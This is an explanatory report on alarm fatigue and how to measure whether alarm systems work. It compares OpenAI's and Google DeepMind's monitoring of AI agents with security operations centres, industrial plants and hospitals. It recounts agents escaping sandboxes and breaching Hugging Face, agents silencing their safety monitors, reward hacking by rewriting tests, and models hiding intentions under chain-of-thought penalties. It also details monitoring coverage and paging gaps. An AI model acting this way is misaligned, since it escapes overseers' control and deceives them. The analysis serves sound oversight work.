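If the reviewer finds something suspicious, a Layer 2 investigator reconstructs what happened. The investigator can check the purpose of an evaluation, because an agent that attacks a server may be doing what a security test requires. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox (the isolated environment where it is supposed to work). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it needs no immediate action. Plants make a similar distinction during alarm rationalization.

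For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the agent's record with network logs, system data and information from earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. This could remove mistakes that the Layer 1 reviewer and the Layer 2 investigator share because both rely heavily on the agent's own record. For example, if an agent writes that it has uploaded a customer's file, both might believe it, but a network log with no upload would show that the file was never sent.

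OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. Having people do the same work would be prohibitively expensive, because at ten minutes a session, the agent service would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers.

OpenAI did not give detection rates in its October description, according to Diario TI, so outsiders can't calculate how many real problems get through all four layers.

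### An incident with no alarm to ignore

The layers can't help with activity they don't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

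Responders had no misalignment alarm to ignore, so the incident is not evidence of alarm fatigue. When a conventional security alert about unusual activity arrived on 19 July, staff investigated, began stopping the evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

People had seen earlier signs, however. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the observation was. OpenAI acknowledges that it escalated early warnings poorly. As with the lender, the information existed but did not reach somebody who could stop the system. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

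CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the monitors could check between 75 and 94 percent of OpenAI's internal activity for agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

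Gaps in coverage reduce the benefit of an accurate monitor. If a monitor catches 90 percent of problems in the traffic it checks, but checks only 75 percent of the traffic, it catches about 68 percent of all problems, assuming they are spread evenly. It catches a smaller share if problems are more common in the unchecked traffic, as they were in July.

### Who gets a page, and when

An alarm that passes through OpenAI's layers can still arrive when nobody is available. When paging is on, high-priority security alarms usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every kind of work. It pages responders at any hour only for frontier training. For other activity, it pages them during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is switched off.

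Even after several rounds of automated checking, OpenAI has too many false alarms to wake people for all of them, which suggests that the problem is hard.

Limiting pages to working hours leaves long gaps. A team that works from nine to six, Monday to Friday, covers 45 of the week's 168 hours. An alarm that arrives just after six on Friday waits 63 hours, and the agents may keep working all weekend.

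OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the simulation, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face. That is plenty of time to respond if someone sees the alert immediately. But if evaluations fall under the working-hours rule, as Diario TI's account implies, all of that time could pass after a Friday-evening escape before anyone saw the alert. In the actual incident, the agents regained internet access on Wednesday 8 July, so the delay would probably have been one night at most.

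Switching off pages for Codex can be defended because an employee has usually asked the agent for something and may notice if it goes wrong, and because there is so much of this traffic that even a low false-alarm rate would wake people constantly. The flags can still go into a queue for the next working day. Severity ratings also prevent some pages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that only incidents rated P0, the highest severity, trigger an immediate page to the security team, and that neither of the two incidents disclosed in October, in which agents silenced safety monitoring, received that rating.

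People can respond fast when somebody is on call. In the September 2026 incident that led OpenAI to stop training its most advanced models, monitors flagged the agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The alarm was about a clear breach, and it reached people with the authority to stop the work. It also came from frontier training, the one area where OpenAI pages people at any hour, so the incident is little evidence of response times elsewhere.

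### If nobody answers within 30 minutes

In August, OpenAI set a rule for its most serious alarms. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to prove that the agent did something wrong, which could take days.

Somebody has to read the alarm and act on it. If nobody responds, the agent continues, so OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alarm within 30 minutes. Some critical alarms can already trigger an automatic pause.

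*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system the company has built that could carry out these pauses. Every research job gets an ID from a central service called Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that ID still has permission. A monitor can end the job through Control Room, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. By contrast, when the lender's overnight check fails, the analyst sees no flags, just as if the check had found nothing.

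OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for the work that goes straight to Layer 1. With that change and the automatic pause, an action taken just after one check could go unchecked for 30 minutes. The alarm might take another 15 minutes to reach the responders, who would then have 30 minutes to answer, so the longest typical delay would be about an hour and a quarter. That would have been fast enough in July, but it is much too slow for an agent that is copying a customer's data.

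An automatic pause still works after many false alarms, when a person might have stopped responding. Suppose one in 20 of the agent service's critical night-time alarms is real, and a real incident that continues until morning costs $500,000. An overnight pause costs $5,000 in delayed work. If pausing prevents the whole loss, it saves an average of 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000 per alarm, so it is worthwhile. It would remain worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 100 was real.

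People could undermine the automatic pause by dismissing alarms too quickly. Ignoring a page used to leave the agent running, but now the agent keeps running only if the responder dismisses the alarm, which colleagues waiting for results may want. After a month of false alarms, dismissing them could become a habit. A service that adopts an automatic pause should require the responder to record the evidence that the alarm was false, and should have someone else check a sample of the dismissals.

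### Why flagged training samples keep their reward

OpenAI deliberately does not use individual flags to correct the model during training. If a monitor flags something an agent did in reinforcement learning, the agent keeps its reward and the sample stays in the training data.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has to repair a program and earns 1 point if the program passes its tests. Honest repairs succeed 30 percent of the time, so they earn 0.3 points on average. The agent can also cheat by rewriting the tests, which always earns 1 point. At first it describes this plan in its chain of thought, where the monitor finds it.

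Suppose the developer now subtracts 1 point for every flag. Cheating openly earns nothing, and honest work still earns 0.3. But cheating without mentioning the plan earns the full point if the monitor doesn't notice. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so the penalty could teach the agent to hide its cheating. Removing flagged samples from training would create the same risk, because the only cheating left to reinforce would be what the monitor missed.

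OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made them hide their intentions. A developer who did this would have fewer flags and a less trustworthy model. Keeping the monitor separate from the reward also lets training continue during investigations.

A valid objection is that the model is still being rewarded for cheating. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it found that increasingly complex cheating had appeared in a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Training reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the cybersecurity evaluations.

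A developer can also use the flags to find faults in training, then correct the tasks or the rewards. In the example, it could protect the tests so that rewriting them no longer earns a point. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the flags from one training step to the next to spot new kinds of behaviour as they develop.

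This separation can't be complete. If researchers keep changing a training run until the flags disappear, they may end up selecting a model that hides its intentions. The pressure should be much weaker than that from an automatic penalty on every sample, because researchers make far fewer decisions and can investigate why the flags fell. OpenAI says that its advanced models have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal. A drop in flags could therefore mean that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding more, even if the monitor never affects a reward.

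### Alarms that go to the customer

OpenAI handles flags differently when customers use its models. It monitors some external use of its most capable models but does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause the conversation and leave the decision to the user.

OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that could work alone for long periods. The monitor could pause a session and alert the employee, who could let the model continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

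OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to read the findings and compare the agent's actions with what they wanted. Users who believe the actions were safe and followed their instructions can sometimes let the agent continue, but those who can't tell should leave it stopped. Some conversations end permanently, including those on mobile devices and those covered by an agreement that OpenAI will not retain the customer's data.

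The user is often a good person to respond to a flag. If an agent deletes a folder, the user knows whether they wanted that, while an OpenAI employee would have to guess. The user also has the authority to stop the task. But someone who badly wants the task finished may approve the agent's actions too easily, and a user who sees one strange incident can't know that a hundred other customers have seen it too.

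Companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more work to do. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review but does not prove that the agent disobeyed. The monitoring system can stop some requests automatically, but for others it can only send an alert to the customer's server. It does not cover requests made through one older interface. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping.

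If the agent service used these models, it would have to decide who receives the alerts and what they do next. OpenAI's guide provides much of the procedure. The service should stop sending further actions for that conversation, avoid retrying the task automatically, save the records and show the available information to the person responsible for the task. That person has to check for damage, because the monitor works after the fact and the agent may already have finished. Even an alert about a successful block doesn't mean the agent has stopped. The service would still need human approval before a payment or a deletion.

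### Monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a similar monitor, a prototype tested on the company's own coding agents. It reviewed a million trajectories after the agents had acted, classified each flagged event by type of threat and escalated its findings to people. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, the system now also monitors the company's Gemini Spark agent live and can catch problems such as accidental data deletion.

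The flagged events came more often from "agent misinterpretation or overeagerness to achieve a user's goal" than from hostile intent, according to Google DeepMind's explanation, quoted in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). These flags are not necessarily false alarms, because an overeager agent can still delete a customer's database. A team that counted only hostile acts as true positives would underestimate the monitor's value and might teach its reviewers to close flags they can act on.

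We also can't tell from the finding how much work the reviewers had, because "most" could mean 51 percent or 99 percent, and the workload also depends on the number of flags. OpenAI's March figures are more useful here because they imply about seven moderate alarms a day.

Google DeepMind's plan for faster threats resembles Los Alamos National Laboratory's rule about interlocks. The plan reserves after-the-fact review for less dangerous actions and calls for automatically blocking particularly risky ones, such as major cyberattacks, before they happen. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers have worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into agents that the company uses internally.

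*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares activation probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both designed to catch people misusing a model. Anthropic's probes screen the user's request and the model's answer for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological dangers, while Google DeepMind's screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. Because both target misuse, their results don't show how well probes would detect an agent acting against its user's intentions. The two problems also need different responses, since a developer can refuse a dangerous request automatically, but somebody may have to investigate what a misaligned agent has already done.

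### Does AI triage remove alarm fatigue?

Computer security teams have much more experience sorting huge numbers of alarms. Many large organizations have a security operations centre, where analysts look for attacks on the organization's computers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on using AI to filter, rank, group and explain these alarms.

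Low base rates are a familiar problem. In one large centre, about 0.01 percent of daily alarms were linked to real attacks. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores, trusting those scores too much, or writing rules that suppress whole categories of alarm. So they make some of their mistakes before they look at any individual case.

An AI filter removes alarms that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them. Suppose a centre gets 100,000 alarms a day, ten of them real, and its analysts can investigate about 1,000. Without a filter, they choose 1,000 at random. The filter keeps nine of the ten real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. If analysts recognize every real attack they investigate, the results are:

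| Daily result | No filter | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms investigated | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Real attacks found | 0.1 | 9 |
| Real attacks missed | 9.9 | 1 |
| Share of investigated alarms that are false | 99.99% | 99.1% |
| Share of all alarms that no analyst investigates | 99% | 99% |

With the filter, the analysts find nine attacks a day instead of one every ten days, and they can now get through the whole queue. But more than 99 percent of the alarms they open are still false, so they have almost as much reason as before to discount each one. If they begin closing alarms unread, they could easily find only three or four of the nine attacks.

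The last row shows why a team has to be careful about which alarms it counts. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of all incoming alarms on which an analyst makes no decision. The filter leaves that rate almost unchanged. If the team counted only the alarms that reached the queue, the rate would fall from 99 percent to zero, even though the filter had removed the other 98,991, including the one missed attack, before any analyst could see them.

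A filter can also preserve old mistakes. Developers may train it on analysts' past decisions about which alarms are harmless. If tired analysts closed some real alarms as false, the filter will learn to remove similar ones and will keep removing them until somebody retrains it, even if the analysts are no longer tired.

*REFINE* (2026), a paper on sorting security alarms, notes that organizations revise their criteria for which alarms are important over time, while many AI systems keep applying fixed ones. It also cites research showing that analysts use language models mainly to understand an alarm, and less often to decide what to do about it. This use leaves the decision with the analyst but does not shorten the queue.

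There is too little evidence from working security centres to say how these effects balance out. Only a few of the 87 core studies in the review by Ndichu and colleagues tested their systems in production or in the field. Most of the others used public datasets or simulations, which can show whether a filter removes the right alarms but not whether an analyst pays more attention to the ones that remain.

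AI triage probably does reduce overload, and in the example it is clearly worth using. But it also means that some attacks are missed at the filtering stage, where no person is looking. A centre can find some of them by sending analysts a random sample of the alarms that the filter removed, much as OpenAI sends 5 percent of the activity that its probes don't flag on to the next stage. With only one real attack among 98,991 removed alarms, a sample of 100 a day would find an attack about once every three years. An AI reviewer could check a far larger sample, but the centre would then have to find out what that reviewer misses.

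## Checking that an alarm system works

A team that filters its alarms, moves a threshold or sends an alarm to someone new needs to know whether people now deal with more of the real problems. Counting alarms won't show this, because switching off the monitor would also reduce the count.

Tests before launch don't establish whether an alarm system will work, either. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, a study of a hospital AI model, notes that researchers often publish similar models without measuring how many alarms they produce. The models that reached hospitals did worse there than in testing, and staff could tolerate them only after suppressing some alerts or changing the thresholds.

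### What each measure can hide

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | Alarms per responder per hour | Floods, and true alarms that somebody switched off |
| Useful share | Alarms that led to a useful action, divided by all alarms | Problems that raised no alarm |
| Standing alarms | The number active for more than 24 hours, and the age of each | Old alarms that restart as new ones every day |
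| Response time | Time from the alarm to the first useful action | Alarms that nobody answered |
| Silenced time | Hours each alarm spends shelved, suppressed or out of service | Alarms with thresholds too high to be reached |
| Incidents with no alarm | Problems that came to light some other way | Problems that nobody has found |

Averages can be especially misleading for alarm rates because they hide bursts. An operator who gets no alarms for 23 hours and 120 in the next hour averages five an hour, which is comfortable by industrial plant standards. The team should also report the number of alarms in the busiest ten minutes.

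It also matters whether the alarm rate is per patient or per responder. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports alarm rates for AI models set to catch 80 percent of sepsis cases. A patient without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in data from a Boston hospital and 0.55 in data from Berlin. Staff looking after 20 such patients would get five alarms an hour in Boston and 11 in Berlin. Silencing the model for four hours after each alarm would cut this to about one an hour in Boston and three in Berlin.

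*Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* sets a strict standard for measuring the share of AI alerts in intensive care that are useful. An alert is actionable only if it leads to a specific, prompt action that staff had not already considered or prioritized. By that standard, a correct sepsis alert about a patient already on antibiotics is not actionable. A team should count such alerts separately from false ones, because the remedy is an earlier warning rather than a more accurate one.

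Average response times can look good because they leave out the alarms nobody answered. If an engineer answers six of ten pages in five minutes each and sleeps through the other four, the average is still five minutes. It's better to report the share of alarms that people answered within the time available, as the team recorded it during rationalization.

### Target rates from industrial plants

Plants have numerical targets for several of these measures. Honeywell's *De-Mystifying Alarm Management Standards* sets out those in the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191:

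| Measure | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | About 6 an hour is acceptable; about 12 is the most an operator can manage | Under 6 an hour is acceptable, 12 is manageable, 30 is probably too demanding, over 60 is very likely unacceptable |
| Busy periods | More than 30 alarms in under 1% of hours; no more than 10 in any ten minutes | In the ten minutes after a major upset, under 10 should be manageable and 20 to 100 is hard to cope with |
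| Time in flood | Under 1% | |
| Long-lasting alarms | Fewer than 5 stale alarms on any day | Fewer than 10 standing alarms in a system with over 1,000 configured |
| Silenced alarms | None outside approved methods | Fewer than 30 shelved in a system of that size, leaving out maintenance |
| Ten most frequent alarms | At most 1% to 5% of the total | |

The limits on long-lasting alarms are not directly comparable, because EEMUA's standing alarms include ones that have lasted less than a day.

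The targets came from industry experience. In 1990 Honeywell, which sells control systems, formed a customer group to study alarm problems. This led to the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which supplied data from its member companies for the first edition of EEMUA 191 in 1999 and helped edit it. ISA published its own standard ten years later, with very similar measures. Honeywell mentions no experiment that established 12 alarms an hour as the limit. The agreement between the standards is weak evidence for the targets, since both draw on the same industries and probably on much of the same experience.

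The hourly rates don't transfer well to AI monitoring. A plant operator sits at a console and can deal with many alarms in a minute or two. If a reviewer at the agent service needs ten minutes for each flag, six flags fill an hour and 12 take two. An engineer on call at night could not handle even one page an hour for long. The lender's useless alarm meets every hourly target because it reaches the analyst only once a day.

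A team can set its own limit on flags based on how long each one takes to handle. If reviewers should spend at most half their time on flags, and each flag takes ten minutes, the limit is three an hour per reviewer.

Some of the other targets depend on the size of the system. ISA's target is that the ten most frequent alarms produce no more than 5 percent of the total, which is reasonable for a plant with thousands of alarms. The lender has only 50 checks, so its top ten would produce 20 percent even if every check fired equally often. Five stale alarms would be a tenth of the lender's checks, so it should investigate the first one. The ban on silencing alarms outside approved methods needs no adjustment.

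### Looking for missed problems

A random sample of unflagged cases, like OpenAI's 5 percent sample, works well for finding missed problems that are fairly common. If 2 percent of the loan applications that pass the lender's data checks contain an error, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one application with an error.

Reviewing a sample of unflagged cases works badly for rare problems. If a sample of *n* cases contains no problems, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). After reviewing 3,000 unflagged sessions and finding nothing, the agent service could conclude only that its monitor misses fewer than one session in 1,000. It could still be missing about 1,000 problems a day.

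Sampling more heavily where problems are likely finds more of them for the same effort. Suppose the monitor misses one problem a day, and half of the missed problems occur in the 20,000 daily sessions that involve passwords or payments. An AI reviewer that checks 1,000 unflagged sessions a day, chosen at random from all unflagged sessions, would find a missed problem about once every 1,000 days. If it chose all 1,000 from the 20,000 riskier sessions, it would find one about every 40 days. Since it would be checking one in 20 of those sessions, each problem it found would represent about 20 in that group. The service should also keep checking a small sample of the other sessions, because its guess about where the problems are may be wrong.

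Another method is to replay past incidents through the current settings. The Hospitalist describes a study that did this for children's heart and breathing rates. Under the existing limits, an estimated 54 percent of measurements in hospitalized children counted as out of range, so the researchers drew up new limits from hospital records. They then checked how the new limits would have affected detection of past cardiac and respiratory arrests and of emergencies that had brought a rapid-response team.

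A replay can include only the incidents that somebody noticed, and those may be the ones that are easy to detect. If a team adjusts its thresholds until every old incident sets off an alarm, replaying those incidents becomes worthless as a test, so the team should leave some out of the tuning and test on them instead. A replay also shows only when an alarm would have gone out, not whether anyone would have answered it.

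Injected test cases can check the responders as well. Late one evening, the lender could feed its monitor a copy of the day's applications with the incomes in cents and see how long the engineer takes to find the fault. A similar test on Guam, with a simulated aircraft flying too low on the approach, would have exposed the blocked warnings immediately.

The agent service could add 50 sessions of staged misbehaviour to its records. If the monitor flags 45, its detection rate is about 90 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 78 to 97 percent. Staged misbehaviour is likely to be more obvious than real misbehaviour, so the estimate is probably too high.

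Test cases can change the reviewers' behaviour too. On a normal day, 9 of the service's 1,009 flags are correct. With the 45 staged cases added, 54 of 1,054 are correct, so reviewers who know about the tests have a better reason to read each flag. The service has to exclude the staged cases from its statistics, or precision will appear to have risen from 0.9 to 5 percent.

### Labelling millions of alarms

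To calculate the useful share, somebody has to decide which alarms led to a useful action, and doing this by hand is slow. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 20 earlier studies that had labelled hospital alarms. In the largest, four nurse scientists in San Francisco checked 12,671 alarms. By comparison, the intensive care units in the Berlin database that Klopfenstein and colleagues used produced almost 13.5 million alarms in under two years.

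A computer program can apply a set of rules to hospital records to label which alarms were actionable. After a low blood oxygen alarm, for example, the program compares the patient's treatment before the alarm with the treatment in the next 30 minutes. If staff increased the oxygen or moved the patient to stronger breathing support, the program labels the alarm actionable. For medicines, it checks the next 15 minutes and counts only changes that counteract the problem. After a low blood pressure alarm, that could mean starting a drug that raises blood pressure or stopping one that lowers it. Medicines that doctors had scheduled in advance don't count.

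The rules cover about half of the alarms. The program labelled more than 1,000 alarms a minute, so it could label all 6.8 million in about five days.

Such labels depend on the accuracy of the records. The staff's software rounded nearly 60 percent of medication times down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounded at 10:02 and a nurse gave a drug at 10:04, the record would show the drug at 10:00, before the alarm, and a simple rule would label the alarm non-actionable. The program can also label too many alarms actionable, because a nurse may have increased the oxygen for some other reason. If three alarms sound during one emergency, a single treatment can cause all three to be labeled actionable.

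Klopfenstein and colleagues did not test their labels at the bedside, and they give no figure for how often labellers agreed. Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. When Drew and colleagues had pairs of nurse scientists label 300 alarms as true or false, the pairs agreed on 95 percent. Their kappa was 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

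A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. In *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*, clinicians judged whether alerts about patients at home needed follow-up. Only a slight majority of the possible pairs agreed, and kappa was about 0.3.

The two studies used different kinds of alarm, so the question may not explain the whole gap. But heart recordings can often show whether an alarm was true, while deciding whether it needed action takes judgement. Before a team reports what share of its alarms were useful, it should have two people independently label the same few hundred alarms. If they often disagree, a rise in that share from 10 to 15 percent may only mean that a different person did the labelling.

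Teams that run AI systems can avoid some of the Berlin program's guesswork. Their software records the exact time of each restart or rollback, and they can ask the responder to link each action to the alarm that prompted it.

### Hospital programmes to reduce alarms

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies. The largest reduction in non-actionable alarms, up to 43 percent, came when Clemenson and Tellson widened the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates on a children's unit by about 15 percent.

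In one study in the review, the total number of alarms rose after nurses tailored the limits to each patient. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. Few of the nine studies measured what happened to patients, so a reduction in alarms is not evidence that patients were safer.

Tailoring alarm limits to each patient depends on nurses finding time to do it. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* examined 337 patients in five units who had set off heart-rate alarms. Staff changed the limits for only 51 percent, and the median wait for the first change was 17.9 hours. The typical change raised the upper limit by five beats a minute, and the alarms did not become less frequent.

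Software can prompt nurses to make these changes. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a Philips program in a 56-bed intensive care unit. Philips had a co-author on the study. When a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside, a window opened if staff had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or if the patient had been outside the alarm limit for more than 20 percent of that time. The nurse could then change the limit or close the window.

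The researchers compared two months before the program with two months after it. The number of medium-priority alarms per hour of monitoring fell by 9 to 16 percent for heart rate, breathing rate and arterial blood pressure. But medium- and high-priority alarms of all kinds fell by only 2.8 percent, from 6.47 to 6.29 per bed per hour, and the total time in alarm stayed the same.

Nurses nevertheless reported an improvement. Before the program, 44 percent said that in the past four weeks they had at least sometimes seen an alarm go unanswered while a patient needed urgent attention. Afterwards, 25 percent said so. The software is unlikely to explain much of this change, because 70 percent of the nurses said they rarely or never saw the window. Only 44 nurses answered the second survey, compared with 66 for the first, and they may not have been typical.

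*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a 20-bed heart and transplant unit that changed the default settings for 17 items on its monitors and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 per patient per day in the ten weeks before the changes to 59.2 in the ten weeks after. (The raw count fell by only 24 percent, because the unit had more patients in the second period.) But the nurses' opinions barely changed. Of the 24 who completed both surveys, 23 said both before and after that nuisance alarms disrupted care. The number who said these alarms reduced their trust went from 21 to 22, and half still wanted more training.

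One reason may be that the alarms the unit left on still interrupted nurses almost as often as before. Nearly all the reduction came from nine types of alarm that the unit had switched off by default. The others fell by only 4 percent, from 58.0 to 55.6 per patient per day.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

Alarms might have fallen in both units even without the programme. In the study by Ruppel and colleagues, the second period was in winter, when the unit's patients were sicker. Sicker patients move less, which can reduce false alarms, and nurses may adjust these patients' alarms more carefully. The unit that Sowan and colleagues studied had moved to a new building and started using new monitors two and a half months before the settings changed, so the "before" figures come from when the nurses were still getting used to the equipment.

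A team that works on its worst alarms will often see an improvement by chance. *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* (2017) studied 300 children in intensive care who had each set off more than 40 alarms in four hours. Many of them would probably have had fewer alarms the next day anyway, after someone replaced a loose sensor or the child calmed down. The researchers included control groups from the same period and an earlier one, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all of the improvement as an effect of the intervention.

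Hospitals also tend to change several things at once, such as the alarm limits, the electrodes and the staff training, so nobody can tell which change worked.

A team with an AI monitor can do better because it can run the old and new settings on the same sessions. Any difference in the alarms must then come from the settings, since the customers and the season are identical. This comparison doesn't show how people respond to the alarms. To measure that, the agent service could randomly assign half its reviewers to the new settings for a month, inject the same test cases for both groups, and compare how many each group deals with.

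### A scorecard

Suppose the agent service adds a second check to one group of alarms and gets these weekly results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 400 | 90 |
| Useful alarms | 20 | 18 |
| Known incidents with no alarm | 2 | 3 |
| Precision | 5% | 20% |
| Problems caught | 20 of 22 (91%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

Precision has quadrupled, but the service now catches a smaller share of the problems. Whether this is an improvement depends on costs. Let C be the cost of one interruption and M the extra harm when the service misses a problem instead of catching it. There are 310 fewer interruptions a week and one more miss, so the change is worthwhile if

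310 × C > M.

If an interruption costs $20, the service breaks even when a typical miss costs $6,200. It gains $5,200 a week if a typical miss costs $1,000, but loses $43,800 a week if a typical miss is a data leak that costs $50,000. The service could avoid much of this trade-off by applying the second check only to alarms about less serious problems.

The comparison is slightly unfair because there were 22 problems in the first week and 21 in the second. If both weeks had had 22, the new settings would have missed about 1.14 more problems than the old ones, and the change would be worthwhile only if a miss did less harm than about 270 interruptions.

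Medical researchers make a similar comparison with decision-curve analysis, which weighs caught cases against false alarms under different assumptions about how many false alarms are acceptable for each caught case. For the sepsis models, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* found a modest benefit in the Boston data if staff would accept many false alarms per caught case, and a limited benefit in Berlin.

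The rise from two misses to three could easily be chance. If the second check had made no difference, the later week would still have had at least three of the five misses half the time. Even with 13 weeks of the same results on each side of the change, or 26 misses and then 39, there would be about a 7 percent chance of a rise that large if nothing had really changed. The fall from 400 alarms to 90 is clear after a week. A team will usually be sure that alarms have fallen long before it can measure a rise in misses, which is a good reason to inject test cases before and after any change.

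The table also assumes that people acted on every true alarm. Suppose reviewers closed four true alarms a week without reading them when they were getting 400 alarms a week, but only one when they were getting 90. They would have dealt with 20 of 26 problems before the change (77 percent) and 18 of 22 after it (82 percent), so the new settings would be better even for the most expensive problems. The service can find out whether reviewers are closing true alarms by having someone reopen a random sample of the alarms they closed.
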